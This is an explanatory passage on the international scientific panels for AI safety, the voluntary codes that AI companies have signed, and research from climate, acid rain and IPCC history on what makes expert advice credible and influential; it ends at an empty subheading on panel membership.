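# International scientific panels on AI safety and how voluntary guidance gains credibility

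## The panels that exist for AI and the voluntary codes they would add to

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts, usually appointed by governments, who judge what the existing research on a question shows. Its members read the studies, weigh them against one another and publish a report on what the evidence supports, how sure they are, and what nobody yet knows. They rarely run their own experiments. People most often compare newer panels with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first assessment in 1990.

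Artificial intelligence (AI) has two international scientific panels. A team of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025. Neither body can give orders. AI companies have meanwhile accepted a growing number of codes of conduct that no court enforces. It is still unclear how a standing panel of scientists could add usable safety practices to these codes, and why anyone would follow advice that no law imposes. Older panels in climate, medicine, finance and food safety have faced versions of both questions.

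The advice would be for both developers and deployers. Developers are organisations that train AI models, such as OpenAI or the French company Mistral. Deployers use a model in their own products or operations, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with one. Some large companies are both, but most deployers have never trained a model and depend on what the developer tells them.

### Finding, principle, practice, standard, law

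People who discuss AI safety often use these five words loosely, and much of the difficulty lies in the steps between them. Watermarking is one example. It hides a signal in a picture, recording or text so that software can recognise the item as machine-made. UN News (2026) reported that Mennatallah El-Assady, a member of the UN Panel, has put it forward as one way to tell human work from AI output.

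A *finding* is a panel's statement of what the evidence shows. It can be true or false, but nobody can comply with it or break it. For example, Bengio's team found in the interim edition of the Safety Report (May 2024) that watermarks help, though people with moderate skill can usually defeat them.

A *principle* states an aim. According to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026, and they include the aim that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design". A company can sincerely endorse that aim without watermarking its AI's output, because it may have a different idea of what transparency requires.

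A *practice* is a specific action that somebody else can check. For example, the developer of an image generator might embed a watermark in every picture, attach a signed record of origin to the file, and test before release how many marks survive cropping and compression. An outsider can download a hundred pictures and see whether the marks are there. An advertising agency that uses the generator needs a different practice, such as keeping the record of origin attached when it publishes the picture.

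A *technical standard* sets out the details that let one company's software read another company's marks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry consortium, publishes a specification of this kind, which defines the format of the signed record and the procedure for verifying the signature. Using it is voluntary unless a contract or a statute requires it.

Unlike a voluntary code, a law can impose penalties. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generative systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images, audio or video. For most firms, the maximum fine for a breach is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

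Everything between the finding and the law is *voluntary guidance*, a statement of what an organisation should do that carries no legal penalty of its own. The finding alone does not settle what that guidance should be. Two people who accept that watermarks help but are easy to defeat could still disagree about using them. One could reasonably conclude that every developer should, because most forgers won't make the effort to defeat them, while the other could conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere. They disagree about how much protection would justify the cost. Most assessment panels deliberately avoid that judgement because their mandates forbid them to be *policy-prescriptive*, meaning to tell governments which policy to choose.

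### How the two AI panels arose

The Safety Report began at Bletchley Park, where the British government held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Governments there backed a review of the science, with Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, as its chair. His team delivered the interim edition in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the members of its advisory panel. The team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The second full edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

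Bengio's team has kept its scope narrow. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and asks what these models can do, what risks they bring and what techniques exist to manage those risks. The chapters on risk management describe what developers do and how well it seems to work, but do not recommend what governments or companies should adopt.

The UN Panel came out of a separate process. Minkara (2026) recounts that a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which advised Secretary-General António Guterres, spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion and concluded that the discussion lacked a shared factual basis. Member states took up the idea of a panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

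That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. Each year they issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, with thematic briefs if they see a need. The resolution also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. It assigns the sharing of "best practices and lessons learned" to the Dialogue and lists no similar task for the Panel. UN News' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) states more explicitly that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

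The General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members, whose term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They first met on 3 March and first gathered in person in Madrid in April. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa became co-chairs, so Bengio now has a leading role in both panels. On 1 July, the members released a preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) described it as a foundation for a first comprehensive report, which is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

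The summary of the *Preliminary Report* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers findings in seven domains, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's members also say that policymakers need evidence to act well, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for firm proof.

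One finding in the full report comes close to identifying who should act. The members wrote that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", as opposed to individual outputs of a system, which points to developers and deployers respectively. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, called that sentence sensible but complained that much of the rest of the report undermines it, because the Panel's definition of AI avoids any reference to the people who build and train the models. Without a human actor in the definition, readers have less to go on in working out what developers and deployers should each change. Even a better definition would not supply the practices themselves, which the mandate leaves to others.

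Ressa told the General Assembly that it had given the world its "first standing independent scientific body on AI", according to a United Nations transcript. The Safety Report is older, but it was commissioned through a series of summits, while the UN Panel is backed by a resolution and has fixed terms and a yearly deadline. The Panel may not be permanent, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it during a review of the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

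### The codes that companies have accepted

Four voluntary texts matter most for AI companies. Governments helped produce all four, and the texts differ considerably in how specific they are.

**The Hiroshima code of conduct.** The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published this code on 30 October 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its eleven actions are for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk-management policies and protect their models against theft. They should also use watermarking where it is technically feasible. The remaining actions concern research priorities,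 technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 governments endorsed the code, but no company signed it. Companies associate themselves with it by answering a common set of questions about their conduct, through a reporting scheme that the OECD opened in February 2025. By the launch, thirteen had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. The code is written for developers rather than deployers. In December 2023 the G7 added guiding principles for "all AI actors", including a twelfth on trustworthy and responsible use, but these are aims, with few checkable actions for a deployer such as a bank or a hospital.

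Sixteen companies accepted the **Frontier AI Safety Commitments** at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The original group was unusually broad, with nine American firms (including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

The central promise is more exact than anything in the Hiroshima code. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, or levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate protection, and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. If the company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework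 exists, but it is harder for them to judge whether the thresholds are any good because each company sets its own. The commitments use "deploy" to mean a developer's release of its own model, and they place no duties on the businesses that then use it.

**The White House accord.** President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies' undertakings cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described the accord as mainly self-regulation.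 All the reported terms concern how the signatories run their own firms, and none applies to the organisations that buy access to their models. The terms also deal more with who checks the companies than with what requirements a safe model must pass. An auditor needs a list of requirements to audit against, and a shared set of practices could provide one.

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security**. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the full text, which has three parts. Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and managing their risks, with non-sensitive results reported in a standard format and placed in a public repository. They accept responsibility according to their role. They also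 promise to share information about serious incidents and to align how they classify them.

Frontier developers have fairly concrete duties. They will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people independent of the developer. They will also build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The evaluation duty applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and only so far as it fits existing arrangements. The developers also acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from openly released models. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

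Deployers again face few obligations. The declaration affirms the responsibility of "all actors in the AI ecosystem" but specifies duties only for policymakers and frontier developers.

Any count of the Paris call's signatories should be dated, because the published lists differ. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society bodies, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. That evening, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) still counted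 six states and ten companies.

The declaration was open to new endorsements, so three governments may have joined overnight. Or the Dutch government may have listed the countries that attended Macron's meeting instead of those that signed. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders of exactly eight other countries attended, and those eight plus France make up the Dutch list. Six states is the safer figure for 10 November. Nobody disputes that the United States, whose Treasury Secretary had taken part in the discussions, had not signed by that date, and neither had China, Google or Meta.

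The wording also varies. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent needs. The Canadian version does not list verification.

Coverage across the lists is patchy. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies associated with all four texts. Google and Meta accepted the Seoul commitments and the White House accord but had not joined the Paris Call by 10 November, while Microsoft had joined the Paris Call but is not among the White House signatories. No Chinese developer appears in the White House accord or on either Paris list. Signing is only the first of four stages of *uptake*, which need to be counted separately: an organisation endorses guidance, writes it into its own policy, carries it out, and lets someone verify that it has.

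The newest text, the Dumfries House Principles, is the one that mentions deployers outright: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). That line does not specify what a proportionate share would be for a hospital or a bank. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said it is "on us to turn these principles into responsible practice", and he named testing, monitoring and clear accountability at each stage of a system's life (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).

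### Who would turn findings into practices

As of early December 2026, no standing international scientific body has the job of deriving the duties in the codes from the two panels' findings. The Paris Call illustrates this separation between panels and codes. It acknowledged the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Evian, a Security Council meeting and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the appeal that leaders of more than twenty countries had made in September. It mentioned neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel, although Bengio's organisation supported the declaration and the Panel had published its preliminary report four months earlier.

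Several existing bodies do part of the job. The Paris signatories recognise a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government institutes compare their methods for testing models. The network focuses on measurement, and a test can show that a model helps with a cyberattack without settling what the developer should do next. The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts advises the officials who enforce the AI Act and can alert them to risks, but its remit is limited to EU law.

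The nearest precedent is also European. Independent experts, Bengio among them, chaired the groups that drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those experts did write practices for developers, after several rounds of comment from companies, academics and civil society. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it gains a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. A purely voluntary international text would lack that support. The drafting groups were also temporary. The case shows that scientists can write such practices when asked, though under conditions that do not exist at the global level.

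Governments have started to discuss a wider framework for managing AI risk. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained the idea to Goldberg shortly before, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill wanted common terminology, comparable evaluations, shared lessons from serious incidents, and safeguards that outsiders can verify, but he did not expect uniform regulation. He also stressed that risks arise wherever an organisation deploys AI without adequate safeguards, not only in the few laboratories that build the largest models. The countries did not meet in Barbados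 to negotiate rules, and the framework remains a request. Its backers hope to make progress at the Global Dialogue in May 2027, at a summit in Switzerland in June and at the G20 summit in Manchester late in the year.

Giving the UN Panel the task, though the obvious shortcut, would be risky. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes such bodies as resting on a "fragile equilibrium". Governments want assessments that fit political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. If the panel also told companies what to do, more people would try to influence it, and its findings might lose some of the trust that makes its advice useful.

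## What makes a panel's advice credible and influential

Researchers were interested in the balance Oweke describes, between the needs of governments and the trust of scientists, long before anyone proposed an AI panel. In the 1990s a group centred on Harvard University began comparing scientific assessments of climate change, acid rain, biodiversity and other environmental problems to learn why governments acted on some assessments and ignored others. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) recall in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that the group at first expected the answer to lie in what the reports contained and how closely their authors worked with policymakers.

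Halfway through its work, the group changed its mind about what makes an assessment influential. In almost every case, the text of the report explained little of its influence, and the process around it explained more: who took part, whose questions the scientists tried to answer, and whether the eventual users thought that anyone had listened to them. The group concluded that an assessment has influence when its users find it salient, credible and legitimate.

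### Three judgements that users make

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines *salience* as relevance to a decision that the user has to make. A farmer needs to know when the rains will start and which crops survive a drought, so an accurate forecast of total rainfall may be of no use to her. Advice also loses salience if it comes too early or too late, or covers the wrong area. The scientists behind the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s asked questions that held little interest for their main audience, the governments in the biodiversity treaty, which largely ignored the result. Organisers make advice salient by asking users, before the work begins, what they have to decide, and by going back to them while it continues.

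*Credibility* is the user's belief that the information is scientifically sound. Few users can check the science themselves, so most judge it by whether scientists or interested parties controlled the work, whether experts they respect took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Peer review and a careful choice of authors therefore add credibility, as does a record of correct predictions, though that takes years to build.

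*Legitimacy* is the user's belief that the process was fair and considered people in their position. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries questioned the process because it included so few of their scientists. Organisers gain legitimacy by involving the people the advice affects, explaining how they chose the participants, and letting outsiders see how they handled objections.

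Because these are judgements, one audience can accept a document that another rejects. Cash and colleagues give the example of groundwater under the American Great Plains. State officials may trust the state's geological survey because it employs the best geologists and sends its work out for peer review, but a landowner may distrust it because its geologists have never seen the conditions on his farm.

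An assessment needs enough of each of the three attributes, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and they change as an issue develops. Clark and colleagues say that meeting all three thresholds seems necessary for influence but does not guarantee it.

Organisers often lower one attribute by raising another. Inviting officials to help set the questions makes the answers more useful, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Without officials, the panel protects its credibility but may answer questions that nobody needs answered. Excluding sceptics and unconventional experts can make the work look more rigorous while making it less fair. Widening the membership for fairness can pull the subject away from what a particular group of users needs. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues point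 to the rules on participation, framing and scope that organisers can adjust to manage these tensions.

Sometimes all three increase together. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers asked scientists questions about the aquifer, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists built the model and had their peers review it, while local technicians supplied readings from the wells. Two intermediaries, the manager of the water district and the county's agricultural adviser, carried questions and answers between the groups, and both were accountable to farmers as well as officials. Several districts in Texas had no such intermediaries, and by the late 1990s their managers wanted to regulate pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their own voters.

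The evidence for the theory is broad but not rigorous. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the best-known version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003), drew on more than 30 case studies. Clark and colleagues wrote that they meant to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses. A researcher who already knows that an assessment failed can nearly always find an attribute it lacked, so the theory risks explaining every outcome in hindsight. A stricter test would record users' opinions of an assessment before they decided whether to act on it. Later researchers have more often applied the framework than tested it. For example, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses the three attributes, calling the first two "quality" and "relevance", to judge how well the committees' design works.

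### Acid rain on two continents

Acid rain allows a fairly direct comparison between North America and Europe, where governments faced the same pollutant in the same decade. Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can fall on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

The US Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980. Its scientists had ten years and about $500 million. President Ronald Reagan's administration preferred research to immediate pollution cuts, so the programme gave it a reason to delay them. Other scientists praised much of the research, which traced two-thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide emissions to electricity generation. The 1987 interim assessment was much less popular, and critics said it played down the damage.

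NAPAP's final integrated assessment was supposed to bring together causes, effects, costs and remedies, but it was unfinished when President George H. W. Bush signed the acid rain law, part of the Clean Air Act Amendments, in November 1990. While Congress was still debating the bills, J. Laurence Kulp, NAPAP's former research director, attacked them in a Cato Institute article as a "crash effort" to cut emissions by about 10 million tons a year at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, credited NAPAP with significant science but also found key gaps in its treatment of the costs and benefits that mattered most to the decision.

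The acid rain law worked well without NAPAP's assessment, so a good policy outcome is poor evidence that an assessment had influence. Congress capped emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits, and emissions fell below the 2010 cap three years early. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* later put the cost at a fraction of what forecasters had predicted. NAPAP was still useful, since legislators drew on a decade of its research about where the acid came from. Congress addressed the problem of salience when it renewed the programme in 1990. According to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*, it specified the questions it wanted answered, starting with the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new law.

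Europe's scientists worked much closer to the negotiators. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna that countries from both sides of the Cold War had founded, developed a computer model called RAINS in the 1980s. The model links each country's emissions to the places where the acid falls. A user sets a ceiling for deposition in every square of a map of Europe, and the program looks for the cheapest set of national cuts that respects all the ceilings. In simplified form, it minimises

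Σᵢ cᵢ(rᵢ), subject to Σᵢ tᵢⱼ(eᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ dⱼ for every square j,

where eᵢ is country i's emissions before any new cut, rᵢ the size of its cut, cᵢ(rᵢ) the cost of that cut, tᵢⱼ the share of its emissions that lands in square j, and dⱼ the ceiling there. A country whose pollution blows onto fragile soil has to cut more, while one whose pollution mostly falls on the sea or on tougher ground can cut less.

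In 1985, governments had agreed on a flat 30 per cent cut without using the model. They based the ceilings in the Second Sulphur Protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, on *critical loads*, the amounts of acid that an ecosystem can absorb without observable harm. Some critical loads could not be met, so the negotiators aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between existing deposition and the critical load. The governments chose that figure themselves, and the scientists could show them what closing 50 or 60 per cent of the gap would cost each country. IIASA also supplied the modelling for the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which covers four pollutants and came into force in 2005.

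IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. The institute is praising its own work, and some of its claims go too far. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* lists the original air pollution convention among the agreements negotiated with the model's help, but governments signed that convention in 1979, before the project that produced RAINS began. There is much better evidence that negotiators used RAINS at Oslo. *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* contrasts Europe, where scientists and policymakers worked together visibly, with the United States, where the law came before the integrated assessment was ready.

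European sulphur emissions fell by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2011. The model was only partly responsible, because heavy industry in the former Eastern bloc collapsed in the 1990s and many power companies switched from coal to gas. Stacy VanDeveer, who studied acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe for Clark and colleagues' book, found that the assessments gained influence there mainly because the political context changed, not because they improved.

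The comparison supports the claim about salience more strongly than the rest of the theory. NAPAP had ample credibility with scientists, but it reported too late to inform the decision and left gaps in the part that legislators needed most. European modellers also had an easier task, since the treaty brought governments back to negotiations every few years, and work that came too late for one protocol could inform the next. NAPAP had one big law to inform, and nobody could have predicted in 1980 when Congress would pass it. The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) similarly advises organisers to identify their audience, and the decisions they hope to inform, when they first define the scope.

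### Experts who enter government

The political scientist Peter Haas offered a different explanation of how science gains influence. In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, he argued that it works through *epistemic communities*, networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, tests for judging whether knowledge is valid, and a policy aim.

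In Haas's account, politicians turn to such experts when a problem is complicated and uncertain. Some then take posts in ministries and international agencies, where they write briefings, draft rules and stay on after the crisis has passed. His main case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria's government at first saw pollution control as a threat to its development, but came to support the regional clean-up plan after marine scientists and like-minded officials had established themselves in its administration. Haas found a similar pattern in Egypt.

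The two accounts overlap, since experts inside a ministry can also make advice more salient, but they differ over what makes advice influential. Cash and his colleagues argued that a well-run process can persuade officials who have no prior connection to the scientists. Haas expected the same report to have much more effect in a country where members of the network hold office, and its influence to fade if they lose their jobs. He also wanted scientists to reach agreement at some distance from politics before bringing it to governments, while Cash and his colleagues wanted users involved from the start.

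Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by studying a single global report read in many countries. They would record, before publication, how many of the report's contributors or their close colleagues held government posts in each country, and ask other officials there how relevant, sound and fair they found the process. They would then track what each government did. Haas's account would be favored if governments with more of these insiders acted on the report more, even where other officials rated the process poorly. If action instead rose with the ratings in countries that had no insiders, the evidence would favor Cash and his colleagues. Governments already inclined to act are more likely to hire the experts in the first place, which would complicate the comparison. Researchers could partly address this by looking at cases where insiders left for unrelated reasons,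 such as retirement.

Evidence from existing cases is mixed. Poland and Bulgaria responded differently to European Union and World Bank assessments, which Liliana Andonova, also writing in Clark and colleagues' book, attributed to differences in the assessment process, from data collection to the final reports. VanDeveer gave most weight to politics outside the assessments, which supports neither account. Both channels exist in AI. Governments have set up institutes that hire safety researchers from the same circles as the Safety Report's contributors, so a ministry's decision to follow the report will not by itself show whether it was persuaded by the document or by its own staff.

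### The Himalayan glacier error

Even an established panel can damage its credibility with one paragraph. The IPCC's 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciologists knew that this was physically implausible, because the largest glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. No peer-reviewed study supported the date, which came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. That report had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's comments.

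The IPCC's review system should have caught the mistake. When Japan's government reviewed the draft, it asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left the claim in. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina that questioned whether the glaciers were retreating so fast. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that its authors had not applied IPCC standards of evidence. The date had not appeared in the summary for policymakers, the part most governments read. But Pachauri's response had made a sourcing error look like arrogance, and the IPCC had no set procedure for handling errors.

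UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. A committee of twelve under the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process successful overall but wanted substantial reforms. It said editors should make sure that authors respond properly to reviewers, and authors should handle unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources more strictly. The committee also asked for an executive committee with some members from outside the IPCC, a chair's term limited to one assessment, a faster way to answer criticism, a conflict-of-interest policy and more consistent statements of uncertainty.

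Governments adopted most of the reviewers' recommendations at meetings between October 2010 and November 2011. They approved a protocol for investigating alleged errors and a rule that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid scientific sources. They also set up the executive committee, but filled it with the IPCC's own office-holders, without the outside members the reviewers wanted. The reforms made another such error less likely, though nobody has shown how much trust they restored.

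It is easy to overstate how much the IPCC's glacier error damaged public trust. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought that global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in late 2008 to 57 per cent around New Year 2010. The pollsters finished their interviews before the IPCC admitted the error, so the error cannot explain the fall. The recession and a controversy over emails stolen from British climate scientists are more plausible causes.

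AI panels are more exposed to this kind of mistake, because researchers and companies publish much of the important evidence without peer review. The Safety Report's rules allow such work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the report's writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it presents its methods and limitations. A strict peer-review rule would leave the report well behind the technology, so the editors have to catch weak sources themselves.

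### Whether expert agreement changes minds

A panel's most valuable product may be a statement that experts agree. Researchers have often tested such statements on the public, mostly about climate change. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest experiments, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Their estimates of scientific agreement moved towards the true figure by 0.47 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Their own belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, and the message had no direct effect on their support for public action.

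Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found a larger practical effect with Covid-19 vaccines in the Czech Republic. In their survey of 9,650 doctors, about 90 per cent trusted the vaccines, but most of the public thought that only about half did. The researchers gave the real figure to a random part of a sample of 2,101 people, and vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points, a difference that lasted for months. The message concerned a specific action people could take within days, and it came from doctors, whom most patients already know and rely on.

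The proxies people use to judge credibility can also mislead them. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2011) showed 1,500 Americans the credentials of an invented scientist. When he described climate change as an established risk, people with individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. His degrees and university post were the same whichever position he took. A panel's distinguished membership may therefore reassure mainly those who already like its conclusions.

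Evidence on officials is rarer. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes on time, which made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. The result suggests that officials respond to evidence when it points to a specific action within their power. However, the mayors learned about studies rather than a panel's consensus, and the letters were cheap and politically harmless. Nobody has run a comparable trial with the reports of an AI panel.

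### Four audiences for an AI panel

Governments need findings in time for their decisions, and the UN Panel's yearly reports suit them much better than the IPCC's six- or seven-year assessment cycles. However, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its reports, so the Panel gains speed but loses some credibility. Governments also disagree about what makes a process fair. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest way to guide the Panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. A finance ministry in a small country may mostly want to know whether the evidence covers systems and languages that its citizens use.

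**Developers** can check much of the science themselves, so a panel's reputation matters less to them than whether its members understand current models. Some of the necessary knowledge exists only inside the companies. Four of the UN Panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology firms, which may reassure developers but could worry governments or campaign groups. Smaller developers also have reason to ask whether a rival's employees are helping to shape the findings. A panel could partly address these concerns by taking technical evidence from every company on the same terms and leaving the conclusions to people no developer pays.

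Bommasani raises a similar problem for AI researchers, whom any panel relies on for evidence. He argues that they will accept a consensus as legitimate if scientists produced it and could easily take part in the process. His preferred host is NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. But he concedes that the conference relies heavily on industry money, and a government that had no part in the process might not accept the consensus as legitimate.

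**Deployers** mostly cannot check the science and have little interest in frontier models themselves. A hospital manager wants to know which tests to ask a supplier for, and what staff should do when the system gives a doubtful answer. The Nebraska case suggests that she would be more likely to trust this advice from an organisation that knows both hospitals and the evidence, such as a medical college or a health regulator, than from a global panel. Cash and colleagues also observe that people accept information more readily when others already accept it, so a few respected hospitals acting on the advice might persuade many more.

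The public judges a panel largely by proxies, and independence from AI companies is one of the few that anyone can understand. A panel on AI also has less agreement to report than climate scientists do. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. A panel that announced a consensus on that risk would be wrong, and its critics could easily prove it. A panel could more safely report where researchers agree, for instance that current safeguards are imperfect, and say plainly where they disagree.

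## Mandate, membership and money

Outsiders who cannot check a panel's science can at least find out who chose its members and who funds it. Governments usually settle these matters before the scientists start writing. The General Assembly specified in some detail how to choose the UN Panel's members but left its rules of procedure almost entirely open. The Safety Report has a simpler structure, with one chair and one host government. Both can usefully be compared with two older bodies, the IPCC and its counterpart for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012.

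### Who sets the questions

The IPCC's member governments approve the outline of each report before the authors start work. IPBES members also choose their topics collectively, after inviting requests from governments, treaty bodies and other organisations. Because governments asked the questions, they have a reason to read the answers, but a government that dislikes a question can try to keep it off the list.

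The UN Panel's members choose their own questions, within a mandate that covers almost every civilian use of AI. This gives them more freedom than IPCC authors have, and more need to explain their choices. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record, Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the members had picked seven themes themselves, looking for subjects that mattered to policymakers.

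In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, ask why the Panel's report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they think the Panel has not explained its choice well enough for readers to tell whether it weighed the risks and found these the most serious, or simply wrote about what its members know best.

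Governments set some limits on the Panel, but the rule against prescribing policy is hard to enforce. The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* describes a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the Panel's proposed answer to the concentration of AI in a few countries. If that is a fair reading, the members have already come close to recommending a policy.

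The Safety Report's narrower scope makes it easier to plan and of less use to a ministry that mainly worries about jobs or schools.

### Who chooses the members

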